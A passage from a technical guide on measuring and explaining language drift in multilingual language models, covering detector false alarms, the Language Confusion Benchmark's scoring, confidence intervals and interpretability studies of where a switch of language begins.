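| Letters, recipes, news and other practical texts | 96 | 100 | 68 | 40 |
| Definitions, word lists and translations | 72 | 100 | 40 | 52 |
| Dialogue | 76 | 100 | 12 | 60 |
| Change of topic partway through | 100 | 100 | 96 | 32 |
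| Explicit constraints, such as no French words | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Overall | 89 | 100 | 63 | 53 |

The Hausa results are credible, at least for GPT-4o Mini, because a detector is unlikely to label all 150 answers as Hausa if many were in another language. In the Fongbe results, GlotLID gave another label to 126 of the 300 answers, most often English (32), Yoruba (24) or French (23). The models may have written in other languages, or they may have written Fongbe that GlotLID failed to recognise.

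When a detector labels an answer requested in Fongbe as "Yoruba", the label alone isn't enough to determine whether the model drifted or the detector made an error. A third possibility is that the answer mixes Fongbe with French sentences. Adjovi and colleagues think that many of the rejected GPT-4o Mini answers contain valid Fongbe mixed with French, but no native speaker checked them.

Tone marks give some independent evidence of whether an answer is in Fongbe, because standard Fongbe spelling requires them. They appeared in 96% to 100% of GPT-4o Mini's Fongbe answers, even though GlotLID rejected almost half of those answers. This is consistent with many of the rejected answers being at least partly Fongbe, although Yoruba uses tone marks too. Only 36% of Gemini's dialogues had tone marks, so real drift is more likely there.

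Differences in answer length complicate the comparison between the models. Gemini's Fongbe answers averaged 18 words, compared with 119 for GPT-4o Mini. Gemini scored 96% on changes of topic, but those answers were only about 15 words long, too short to show whether it would have stayed in Fongbe.

Running GlotLID on human-written Fongbe texts of similar length and subject could separate the two explanations. If it also labelled many of those texts as Yoruba, the Yoruba count would be weak evidence about the models. Someone would still have to read the answers. Anyone who knows English could check the 32 labelled English, but checking the 24 labelled Yoruba requires a reader who knows both Fongbe and Yoruba.

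### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones when drift is rare. In an invented example, a tester requests 1,000 answers in Urdu, and 10 come back in Arabic. The detector chooses only between these two languages and is right 98% of the time on each.

| | Really Arabic | Really Urdu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as Arabic | 9.8 | 19.8 | 29.6 |
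| Labelled Urdu | 0.2 | 970.2 | 970.4 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 30 answers, and only 33% of the flags (9.8 / 29.6) are correct. The tester would report a drift rate of 3% when the true rate is 1%. If 300 of the answers were in Arabic, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct, so the problem comes from the rarity of drift as much as from the detector.

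The same arithmetic applies to collecting training text from the web. Fedorova and colleagues cite a detector with a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data. When its developers used it to collect web text in many languages, the collections had a median precision of 5%.

If the error rates are known, a tester can correct the total. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 98%, the estimate is:

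true rate = (0.0296 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.01

This correction is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the tester wrongly believed the rate was 1%, the formula would give a drift rate of about 2%, twice the real one. The correction also doesn't show which answers drifted.

Someone who reads Urdu and Arabic therefore has to check the flagged answers, preferably without seeing the detector's label. With 30 flags, this takes little time. They should also check some unflagged answers, particularly those where the detector's confidence was low. If the 10 drifted answers were in Punjabi and the detector caught only six, a random sample of 100 unflagged answers would have only about a 35% chance of including any of the other four.

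False alarms may also be more common on some topics. Urdu answers about Ramadan contain more Arabic names and religious terms than answers about car repair, so a detector might flag more of them even if the model never drifts. A tester could then wrongly conclude that religious topics make the model drift. To avoid this, the tester can measure the false-alarm rate on human-written Urdu texts about each topic.

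### Quotations, names and loanwords

Most detectors give a text one label, which works poorly for an Urdu answer that quotes a verse of the Quran in Arabic. If the verse is long and the explanation short, the detector may label the whole answer Arabic. Checking each line separately will probably flag the verse even if the rest of the answer is perfect Urdu.

Researchers who build test sets often simplify texts that mix languages. *PALI* used automatic rules to remove quoted sentences and sentences that mixed languages, although some mixing probably remained. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked annotators to label a mixed line by its dominant language. Both choices make sense for testing a detector, but in a drift test they could hide the errors the tester is looking for. It is better to mark each foreign passage, decide why it is there, and run the detector on the rest.

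The following rules are one reasonable way to do this, and the tester should fix them before seeing any answers.

| In an Urdu answer about Ramadan | Counts as drift? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A Quranic verse in Arabic, explained in Urdu | No | Quotation in Arabic, with its length |
| A Quranic verse in Arabic, also explained in Arabic | Yes, the explanation | Partial drift into Arabic, without the verse |
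| "Iftar", the evening meal, in Urdu script | No | Nothing, since this is an ordinary Urdu word |
| "Iftar" in Latin letters | No | Script error |
| The name of a mosque in Cairo | No | Name, plus a script error if it isn't in Urdu script |
| An English sentence about drinking water | Yes | Partial drift into English |
| An English medical term with a common Urdu equivalent | Depends on the rule chosen | Borrowed term, with the score both with and without it |

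The exception for quotations should cover only real quotations that are relevant to the request. Otherwise, a model could make a page of Arabic exempt by putting it in quotation marks. The wording of the Quran is fixed, so a program can look up a supposed verse after removing vowel marks and unifying letter codes. If it finds no match, a person should check whether the model misquoted the verse or made it up. If the user asked for no Arabic at all, even a genuine verse breaks the instruction and should not be exempt.

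Urdu has many loanwords from Arabic, Persian and English. The tester can use a dictionary to decide whether an older loanword counts as Urdu, but for newer technical terms the best test is whether Urdu speakers would use the word in the same kind of text. If two readers disagree, the tester can record the word as uncertain and report the result with and without it.

Before running the detector, the tester should also remove web addresses, numbers and code. If only a few words are left, a person should label their language. The record for a good answer might read: "Target Urdu, main text Urdu, one Quranic quotation in Arabic (14 words, excluded), no drift." If the tester later decides that untranslated quotations should count, they can rescore from these records without rereading the answers.

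## Building a test and scoring the results

A tester who can label each answer's language still has to choose the prompts and turn the labels into a score. The Language Confusion Benchmark by Marchisio and colleagues works well for catching drift into English, but it needs changes to measure drift between related languages.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The benchmark covers Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. It has 2,600 monolingual prompts and 4,500 cross-lingual ones. The cross-lingual prompts are all in English and include an instruction to answer in one of the other 14 languages.

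| Part | Source | Kind of prompt | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | Aya | Questions people wrote in their own language | 9 |
| Monolingual | Dolly | Machine translations that fluent speakers corrected | 10 |
| Monolingual | Okapi | English instructions that ChatGPT translated | 13 |
| Monolingual | Native prompts | New questions in Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean | 19 |
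| Cross-lingual | Okapi | Synthetic English instructions | 15 |
| Cross-lingual | ShareGPT | Opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations | 18 |
| Cross-lingual | Complex prompts | New English prompts with several demands each | 159 |

One of the complex prompts asks the model to pick out the statistical techniques in a text, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarise the text in 100 words. The prompt ends with "Reply in Turkish."

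Marchisio and colleagues built and ran the test as follows:

1. They removed prompts that call for a single word, a list, code or mathematics, because detectors handle such answers badly. They also removed questions about Western topics such as American national parks, since English names in the answers could cause false alarms.
2. They added a language instruction to the English prompts, at the start, at the end or within the request ("Generate an essay in Korean").
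3. Each model wrote at most 100 tokens per prompt.
4. They split each answer at its line breaks and ran fastText on every line of more than four words.
5. They searched the answers for stray foreign words.

The 100-token limit reduces the compute the test needs, but a model that switches language in its third paragraph will pass. The limit also favours models that split words into many small tokens, because they write less text within it and so have fewer chances to make a mistake.

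Every prompt is a single message in a single language, so the benchmark doesn't cover users who switch or mix languages. To add Urdu to the cross-lingual part, a tester only has to change "Reply in Turkish" to "Reply in Urdu". The monolingual part would need new prompts, preferably from Urdu speakers.

### Pass rates

The benchmark's main scores are the line pass rate (LPR), the word pass rate (WPR) and a combination of the two, the language confusion pass rate (LCPR):

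LPR = answers with no wrong-language line / all answers

WPR = answers with no wrong-language line or word / answers with no wrong-language line

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

The word pass rate excludes answers that failed the line check, so that the same error doesn't count twice. This can make it misleading by itself. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in perfect Arabic, its word pass rate is 100%, because only the Arabic answer is checked for wrong words. Its line pass rate is 1%. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays close to the lower one, so here it is about 2%.

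In the following invented set, a model has answered ten English prompts that asked for Urdu.

| Number of answers | Content | Line check | Word check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Entirely in Urdu | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | Urdu with an Arabic word that Urdu doesn't use | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | Urdu with the English word "water" in a sentence | Pass | Fail |
| 1 | Urdu with one line in English | Fail | – |
| 1 | Entirely in English | Fail | – |
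| 1 | Entirely in Arabic | Fail | – |

Seven of the ten answers pass the line check, and six of those seven pass the word check:

LPR = 7/10 = 70%

WPR = 6/7 = 85.7%

LCPR = 2 × 0.700 × 0.857 / (0.700 + 0.857) = 77.1%

The share of answers that pass both checks is 60%, which is lower than the combined score. This share equals LPR × WPR and is easier to explain to someone deciding whether to use the model.

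Only five answers are actually clean; the word check missed the Arabic word. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the check looks only for English words, using a dictionary without capitalised entries. For languages in the Latin script, it looks only for characters from other scripts. It would therefore miss a Punjabi word in an Urdu answer or a Spanish word in a Portuguese one.

Marchisio and colleagues deliberately kept their word check narrow, because the best models' stray words in non-Latin-script text were mostly English and language models weren't accurate enough at labelling individual words to act as judges. That was sensible for a general benchmark, but to measure drift between related languages, a tester has to replace the word check with word lists for the languages a model is likely to drift into, or with readers who know those languages.

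Scores with the same name may not be comparable across papers. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) credits its WPR and LPR to Marchisio and colleagues but defines them differently. It defines WPR as the share of all tokens in the target language, and LPR as the share of sentences with at least 90% of their tokens in that language. *TLPO* also uses WPR for a share of words. On the benchmark's cross-lingual prompts, the models in *TLPO* averaged 99.87% on this measure, but only 93.66% of their answers were free of stray words. A reader who mistook the first figure for a share of answers would badly underestimate the problem.

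### Results since 2024

The first results differed widely between models. The table gives line pass rates, in percent, for some of the models that Marchisio and colleagues tested.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Complex cross-lingual prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
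| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 90.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 82.1 |

Llama 3 passed none of the Korean monolingual prompts, mainly because it tended to answer in English. Its successor, Llama 3.1, passed all of them. By the end of 2024, the better models made few errors on monolingual prompts, and most of the remaining errors were on complex cross-lingual ones. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain these errors, since the researchers found no clear pattern when they grouped prompts by length.

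*Command A* (2025), a report by the Canadian company Cohere on its model of that name, gives cross-lingual line pass rates for nine large models.

| Model | Average | Lowest-scoring language |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ Refresh | 95.5 | Indonesian, 89.0 |
| Command A | 93.0 | Indonesian, 84.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.0 | Indonesian, 86.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.8 | Indonesian, 78.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3 | Korean, 78.9 |
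| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.6 | Chinese, 79.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.6 | Indonesian, 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | Indonesian, 80.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 75.9 | German, 64.7 |

Cohere also created the benchmark, so it may have paid more attention to this kind of error than its competitors did. Small differences in the table mean little, since GPT-4o scored 92.4% in the 2024 paper and 88.9% here, perhaps because Cohere tested a different version of the model or used different settings.

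Detector errors may partly explain the low scores for Indonesian. In 2024, eight models passed at least 98% of the monolingual prompts overall, and Indonesian was the weakest language for every one of them. It would be odd for eight models from three companies to share that weakness. Indonesian is very close to Malay, and fastText may have labelled some correct Indonesian lines as Malay. But Llama 3.3 scored 92.1% on Indonesian in the cross-lingual test, so the other models' answers may also contain real drift. The pass rates can't settle this because they don't show which language the detector found instead.

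All nine models are now old, and the 2026 results on the benchmark are for small models. *TLPO* tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. When English words were ignored, 93.66% of the cross-lingual answers passed, ranging from 87.84% in Arabic to 96.98% in Japanese. When every English word counted as an error, only 43.88% passed. About half of the answers therefore contained some English but no other foreign text, so the pass rate depends heavily on whether the tester accepts English technical terms.

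Those figures come from a check of each character's script, not from fastText. The researchers reviewed 10,937 flagged cases and found nine false alarms. Their claim that missed errors are practically impossible is true only of drift into another script. The check can't flag Chinese characters in a Japanese answer, for example, because Japanese uses them too.

*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* ran the original line check on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, with four worked examples in the prompt. The models again drifted significantly more in languages with non-Latin scripts than in those with the Latin script.

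The closest evidence for larger recent models comes from a different test and covers only changes of script. *Language Confusion Gate* reports that in a translation task, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's answers contained stray Latin letters and 0.57% contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 5.07% and 2.27%.

### Language Confusion Entropy

A pass rate treats an answer with one wrong line the same as an answer with ten. Chen and colleagues wanted a score that reflects the mix of languages, and proposed Language Confusion Entropy:

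H = − Σ_expected (1 − p) log p − Σ_unexpected p log p

Here p is the share of the output in a given language, counted in lines or words. The first sum runs over the languages the tester expects, and the second over all others. For the benchmark, Chen and colleagues count both the target language and the language of the instruction as expected.

The score is calculated from the language shares that detectors find in the finished text, not from the probabilities that the model gave each token. It therefore doesn't measure the model's uncertainty, although it is described that way. A model could be very unsure at every step and still produce an answer with a score of zero.

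Suppose a user asks in English for an answer in Urdu, and gets ten lines, six in Urdu, three in Arabic and one in English. With natural logarithms, the terms are:

- Urdu (expected): −(1 − 0.6) × ln 0.6 = 0.20
- English (expected): −(1 − 0.1) × ln 0.1 = 2.07
- Arabic (unexpected): −0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.36

The total is 2.64, rounded once at the end. Most of it comes from the single English line, not the three Arabic ones. Because of the factor (1 − p), an expected language adds more to the score the rarer it is in the answer. This makes sense for Urdu, because an answer with little Urdu is a bad answer, but not for English, which nobody wanted in the answer.

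Answers in only one language cause a worse problem. If an expected language is missing, its p is 0 and the logarithm is undefined, so the tester needs a rule for zeros. The tester can skip missing languages, which happens automatically if a program sums only over the languages it has detected, or replace zero with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows the score under each rule, first when both Urdu and English are expected and then when only Urdu is.

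| Answer to a request for Urdu | Urdu and English expected, zeros skipped | Urdu and English expected, zeros replaced | Only Urdu expected, zeros skipped | Only Urdu expected, zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely in Urdu | 0 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entirely in English | 0 | 23.0 | 0 | 23.0 |
| Entirely in Arabic | 0 | 46.1 | 0 | 23.0 |
| The ten mixed lines | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the program skips zeros, an answer entirely in Arabic or entirely in English gets the same perfect score as one entirely in Urdu. The mixed answer scores the worst of the four, even though it contains some Urdu.

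As long as the formula counts English as an expected language, swapping Urdu and English doesn't change the score. An answer entirely in English therefore scores the same as a perfect Urdu answer, whatever rule is used to replace zeros, even though drift into English is the most familiar error.

Only the last column ranks the correct answer first and the two complete failures last, but the size of its penalty is arbitrary. Replacing 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻⁶ would change the penalty to 13.8.

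The entropy score tends to fall as the line pass rate rises. Across the models and languages that Chen and colleagues compared, the rank correlation was −0.87 for cross-lingual prompts and −0.72 for monolingual ones. Models that often drift completely probably also drift partially, and the partial cases raise their entropy. A tester who relies on entropy alone could still miss drift in a model that always switches completely into a single wrong language.

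Chen and colleagues present the score as a supplement to pass rates, and it should not replace them. A tester who wants to know how much of an answer drifted can calculate the share of its lines that are in the target language. This share is easy to understand and needs no rule for zeros. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports a version of it alongside the line pass rate.

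### A table of target and destination languages

Unlike these scores, a table with the target languages as rows and the languages of the answers as columns shows which language a model drifted into. The figures below are invented and assume 200 prompts per language, with five answers to each prompt.

| Target language | Answers | In target | English | Hindi | Arabic | Mixed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
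| Urdu | 1,000 | 940 | 12 | 3 | 38 | 5 | 2 |
| Bhojpuri | 1,000 | 610 | 20 | 350 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Arabic | 1,000 | 985 | 13 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |

The table shows that the model mostly has trouble with Bhojpuri, writing Hindi instead, and that Urdu drifts into Arabic three times as often as into English. Neither pattern is visible in the average language fidelity of 84.5%. An instruction such as "Do not answer in English" would fix very little of this drift. The Hindi column is also the first place to look for detector errors, since software easily confuses Hindi and Bhojpuri.

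A tester should make separate tables for monolingual and cross-lingual prompts and keep mixed answers in their own column. For each mixed answer, the tester can list the foreign language and the share of lines affected.

Each row needs its sample size, because a few hundred answers can't establish a low rate of drift very precisely. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

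[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The benchmark has only 100 monolingual prompts in Korean. If a model passes 98 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%, so it may be no better than a model that passes 95. A model with no errors in 100 answers could still have a true error rate as high as 3.7%. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents in several languages, reports a confidence interval for each language, and a drift test could do the same. In English, for example, the model Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7%, with an interval of 47% to 56%.

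Asking each question several times helps find occasional drift. If a prompt leads to an Arabic answer 10% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss it. Five attempts have a 41% chance of catching it, and ten have a 65% chance. *Language Confusion Gate* ran each of its coding prompts ten times for this reason. The repeats should use the real product's sampling settings, since drift can depend on them.

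However, five answers to one prompt provide less information than single answers to five prompts, because the same wording may cause the same error each time. Using n = 1,000 in the formula for the Urdu row would therefore make the interval too narrow. A better method is to draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's five answers together, and recalculate the rate. The tester repeats this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

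Recording how the errors are spread over the prompts also helps to identify their cause. The 38 Arabic answers in the Urdu row could come from eight prompts that nearly always fail, in which case the tester should look for something those prompts have in common. They could also come from 38 prompts that each failed once, which is more likely to be due to chance in the sampling.

### Scoring correctness separately

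Some tests score language and answer quality separately, since a model can get one right and the other wrong. Ukarapol and colleagues, for example, did this for their news summaries. In the translation test in *Language Confusion Gate*, GPT-5-Chat rarely used the wrong script but had the lowest BLEU score of five leading models, 10.66 compared with 21.77 for Claude Sonnet 4. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation, so a low score can mean bad translations or just different wording. The script check would not have revealed either one.

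The simplest method is to mark each answer separately for language and content, then count each combination. In this invented example, the model has answered 100 factual questions, each with an instruction to reply in Urdu.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Urdu | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| In another language | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Language fidelity is 80%, correctness is 85%, and 70% of the answers are both correct and in Urdu. The last figure matters most to a user who reads only Urdu. The other two help a developer decide what to fix, because improving factual accuracy won't fix the 15% of answers that are correct but in the wrong language.

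A program that compares each answer with an Urdu reference text would mark those 15 answers wrong and put correctness at 70%. The unlearned Qwen2 model in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* is an extreme case, since its Chinese answers to questions in other languages scored zero regardless of their content.

To avoid this, the grader should see the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and be told to ignore the language. Numbers and dates are easy to compare once a program has converted Urdu and Arabic digits to a single form. For longer answers, the grader has to be able to read every language that appears. If that isn't possible, the tester can translate all the answers into one language, including those already in Urdu, so that translation errors don't affect only the drifted ones.

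A language model can do the grading, but the tester should first check that an answer's language doesn't affect its correctness score. One way is to have someone translate some correct Urdu answers into Arabic and submit both versions. If the grader accepts the Urdu version and rejects the Arabic one, the score depends partly on language.

Testers sometimes report correctness only for answers in the target language. In this example, that is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. That figure can make comparisons between models misleading. If a model tends to drift on hard questions, leaving out the drifted answers also removes hard questions, so the model looks more accurate than it is.

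## Finding where the switch happens during generation

A score measures how often a model drifts, but to find the cause, a tester has to look at individual answers. The place to start is the confusion point, the position where the first wrong-language token appears. Marchisio and colleagues give two examples of what can happen next. In one, Mistral's Mixtral model, asked in Chinese what oil is used for, listed frying and grilling in Chinese, then switched to German mid-sentence and stayed in German. In the other, Command R put the English word "would" into a Korean sentence and immediately returned to Korean.

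### One answer, word by word

Suppose the model has started answering the user in Lahore in Urdu and has just written *iftar mein* ("at iftar"). The table shows invented probabilities for the next word, treating each word as one token. With a top-p cut-off of 0.75, only the four named words remain candidates. These words form the nucleus, and drawing one of them at random is called nucleus sampling.

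| Next word | Language | Probability | Probability within the nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *khajoor* (dates) | Urdu | 30% | 36.6% |
| *pani* (water) | Urdu | 24% | 29.3% |
| *tamr* (dates) | Arabic | 16% | 19.5% |
| *phal* (fruit) | Urdu | 12% | 14.6% |
| All other words | – | 18% | – |

About one time in five, the software draws *tamr*. It makes sense as food advice, but it's in the wrong language.

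The model then predicts the next word from a text that ends in Arabic. If the Arabic word *wa* ("and") now has a probability of 60% and the Urdu word *khayen* ("eat") has 25%, only these two are in the nucleus, and the software draws *wa* 71% of the time. After *wa*, the Arabic word *halib* ("milk") might have a probability of 85%, which fills the nucleus by itself, so the answer can't return to Urdu by the third Arabic word.

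A tester who looked only at *halib* would conclude that the model was certain about writing Arabic. The uncertainty was two words earlier, so the tester has to examine the first wrong word. With slightly different probabilities, *khayen* would have followed *tamr* and the answer would have continued in Urdu, just as the Korean answer continued in Korean after "would".

### How uncertain the model is at that point

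Shannon entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = − Σ p log p

It is 0 when only one token is possible and highest when all candidates are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the nucleus in the table has an entropy of 1.33, and the nucleus that contains only *halib* has an entropy of 0. Unlike Language Confusion Entropy, it measures the model's uncertainty.

Marchisio and colleagues looked at where the language switched in 15 answers that Command R wrote to Chinese prompts, with a top-p of 0.75. Five of the answers contained English, and nine of the 1,500 token positions were confusion points, where the model switched to the wrong language.

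| Positions | Average nucleus size | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 confusion points | 3.56 | 1.228 |
| 1,491 others | 1.61 | 0.356 |

The drifted answers were slightly less uncertain on average than the answers without any English, with an entropy of 0.353 compared with 0.365, but their uncertainty was concentrated at the switches. At one switch, the English word "called" was only the third most likely candidate, but it still had a 22.1% chance.

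Nine confusion points from one model and one pair of languages are very little evidence. Sampling also explains part of the difference, because the software can draw a less likely token only if the nucleus contains at least two tokens. A fairer test would compare the confusion points with positions where the software drew a less likely Chinese token.

High entropy alone would also be a poor way to detect a switch, because uncertainty usually just means that several words in the right language would fit. If just 5% of the other positions were as uncertain as the confusion points, those positions would outnumber the confusion points eight to one.

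In other cases, the wrong token is the most probable candidate, as it was at 56.74% of the confusion points in Qwen3-8B (reported in the first section). This doesn't contradict the Command R result, since a token can rank first with a probability of only 30%.

*Language Confusion Gate* offers a partial explanation for why wrong tokens can rank so high. Each token has an output embedding, a list of numbers that the model compares with its internal state, h, to calculate the token's score:

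score = length of h × length of the embedding × cosine of the angle between them

A token with a long embedding can get a high score even if it doesn't fit especially well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of the Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the 5% of tokens with the longest embeddings, compared with 0.14% of the tokens in scripts other than Chinese, Japanese and Latin. In one example, dividing each token's score by the length of its embedding removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. Embedding length could help explain Chinese characters in a Hebrew answer, but it doesn't explain a switch from Urdu to Arabic, because both languages use scripts in the group with few long embeddings.

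The switch may start building before the confusion point. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate "features", some of which respond mainly to one language. In five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the Chinese feature grew stronger over the last few tokens before an answer switched to Chinese. When the researchers subtracted this feature just before the switch, fewer answers switched. Subtracting the English feature made little difference, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

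*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes the same experiments, suggests that an unusually strong feature could be an early sign of a switch. But an average over answers that switched doesn't show how often the feature rises when no switch follows.

### Reading the layers of a model

A language model computes the probabilities at a confusion point through a stack of layers, each of which updates the model's internal state. After the last layer, the model converts this state into a score for every token. The analysis tool LogitLens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer, to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. TunedLens adds a learned correction for each layer, which makes the readings more reliable.

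In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze used TunedLens to study Llama 3 8B. On the monolingual part of the Language Confusion Benchmark, the model passed the line check only 36.5% of the time, while a version with extra training on multilingual chats passed 96.8% of the time.

They first tested how much the confusion point matters. In each drifted answer, they replaced the first wrong token with the one the multilingual version produced, then let the original model continue. The pass rate rose to 68.9%, so changing a single token fixed about half of the failed answers. Italian rose from 34% to 86%, but Turkish only from 33% to 50%. This is evidence that one wrong token can lead the model to continue in that token's language, and it is much better evidence than the nine points from Command R.

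For Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, the researchers then looked at the ten most probable tokens after each layer, just before the confusion point, and did the same for answers that stayed in the right language. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both groups. In the last few layers, tokens in the target language became more common than English ones in the answers that stayed in the right language, but not in those that drifted. The researchers conclude that drift happens when the model fails to move from a mostly English internal representation to the target language.

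The result for the last layer is partly true by definition, because the drifted answers are the ones where a wrong-language token came next. The more informative finding is how late the two groups separate. The counts are also rough, because the researchers labeled single tokens with fastText, which is unreliable on short texts. This is less of a problem for Arabic and Chinese than for Portuguese and Turkish, which share an alphabet with English.

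### Switching off 100 neurons

To test whether the last layers cause the drift, Nie and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is a small unit that adds a fixed pattern to the internal state, with a strength that depends on the input. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 in each layer. The researchers scored each one by how much it raised the log probability of the token at the confusion point:

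importance = log P(token, with the neuron) − log P(token, without it)

The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the last layers. The score is somewhat biased toward late layers because it measures a neuron's direct effect on the token but not its effect on later neurons.

Many of these neurons have general functions, and switching them off could damage the model, so the researchers compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons to set to zero while the model writes. Choosing those that most often ranked among the top 300 barely changed the share of lines in the target language, which went from 35.7% to 35.8%. Choosing those with the highest total importance raised it to 67.1%. Choosing those whose importance fell most in the multilingual version of the model worked best, raising it to 77.8%.

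The table shows the percentage of lines in the target language for this last method.

| Language | Original model | After editing | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 39.8 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 24.0 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Arabic | 33.4 | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| Hindi | 16.5 | 82.7 | 97.5 |
| Turkish | 37.6 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Japanese | 17.4 | 50.0 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 23.5 | 40.3 | 100.0 |
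| Average of 14 languages | 35.7 | 77.8 | 97.9 |

This is a big improvement for such a small change, and it shows that these neurons help cause the drift. When the researchers chose neurons using one set of prompts and tested them on another, the share of correct lines still rose from 39.9% to 74.3%. But the claim that editing matches multilingual training for most languages is too strong, because editing came within five percentage points for only three of the 14 languages (Italian, Chinese and Portuguese). The published abstract says "many languages" instead.

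The effect on quality seems small on average, though the tests were limited. Accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Accuracy fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese but rose from 46% to 52% in Turkish. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones hardly changed (98.4% and 98.2%).

Perplexity, which measures how badly another model predicts the text, fell from 25.8 to 21.8. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but many of the original answers were in English and the edited ones were not, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. None of these tests measures whether the answers to the benchmark's questions were correct.

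Editing neurons is more useful for explaining drift than for fixing it. Choosing which neurons to edit requires a multilingual version of the same model, and anyone who has that version can use it instead.

### When the first word is already wrong

The failed-transition account seems to fit answers that start in the right language and slip into English. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes such answers and suggests that models slip into English because English tokens are so common in the training data. The account fits slips into other languages less well, because a model that simply failed to leave English should produce stray words in English. Oh and colleagues saw Chinese and Cyrillic text in the middle of answers to prompts that mixed only Korean and English, and *TLPO* shows a Korean answer by Llama 3.1 8B with Ukrainian words in it.

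The Ramadan answer differs because it was in fluent Arabic from the first word, with no Urdu before it. The confusion point is the first token, which the model predicts from the prompt alone.

Most of the drift in Llama 3 8B was probably of this kind too. The model passed the line check in 36.5% of answers, and 39.9% of all lines were in the right language. If the failed answers had typically switched halfway through, far more lines would have been correct. An answer that switched within its first line would look the same in these figures as one that was in the wrong language from the start, but such a switch would still be very early.

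So the experiments do apply to answers that are in the wrong language from the start, at least when that language is English. Replacing one token or switching off late neurons corrected the language in many of them. The layer readings can't show whether the model failed to move into the target language or was already on course to answer in English, because English tokens would dominate from the middle layers to the end in both cases.

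Several findings suggest that the language is often settled earlier:

- Before instruction tuning, Llama 3 70B passed 94.7% of the monolingual prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. The tuned version passed 12.1%, according to Marchisio and colleagues. The model could clearly write these languages, so the tuning must have made it answer in English.
- When Marchisio and colleagues varied Command R's temperature and top-p on cross-lingual prompts, the word pass rate ranged from 80.1% to 94.6%, but the line pass rate only from 64.0% to 68.2%. Unlucky draws can explain many stray words, but they don't seem to explain most of the lines in the wrong language.
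- *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes late layers that read the language from information already present in early layers. If that information is wrong, the late layers can work perfectly and still produce the wrong language.
- In the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian, the internal state already reflected a guess about the user's first language, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

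The layer where the language becomes clear also differs between models. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found that target-language tokens emerged mainly in layers 25 to 30 of English-centred models such as Llama 3.1. In other models, the language was unclear at first and became clear gradually.

The evidence is even weaker for drift from Urdu into Arabic, because Nie and colleagues did not test Urdu and counted only English and target-language tokens. A failed transition out of English would produce an English answer, so something else must make Arabic more likely than both Urdu and English. It could be the topic, the script or the training data.

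### A routine for one drifted answer

A tester can narrow down the cause of a drifted answer in four steps. The first three work with any model that lets the tester supply the start of an answer, and the fourth requires token probabilities.

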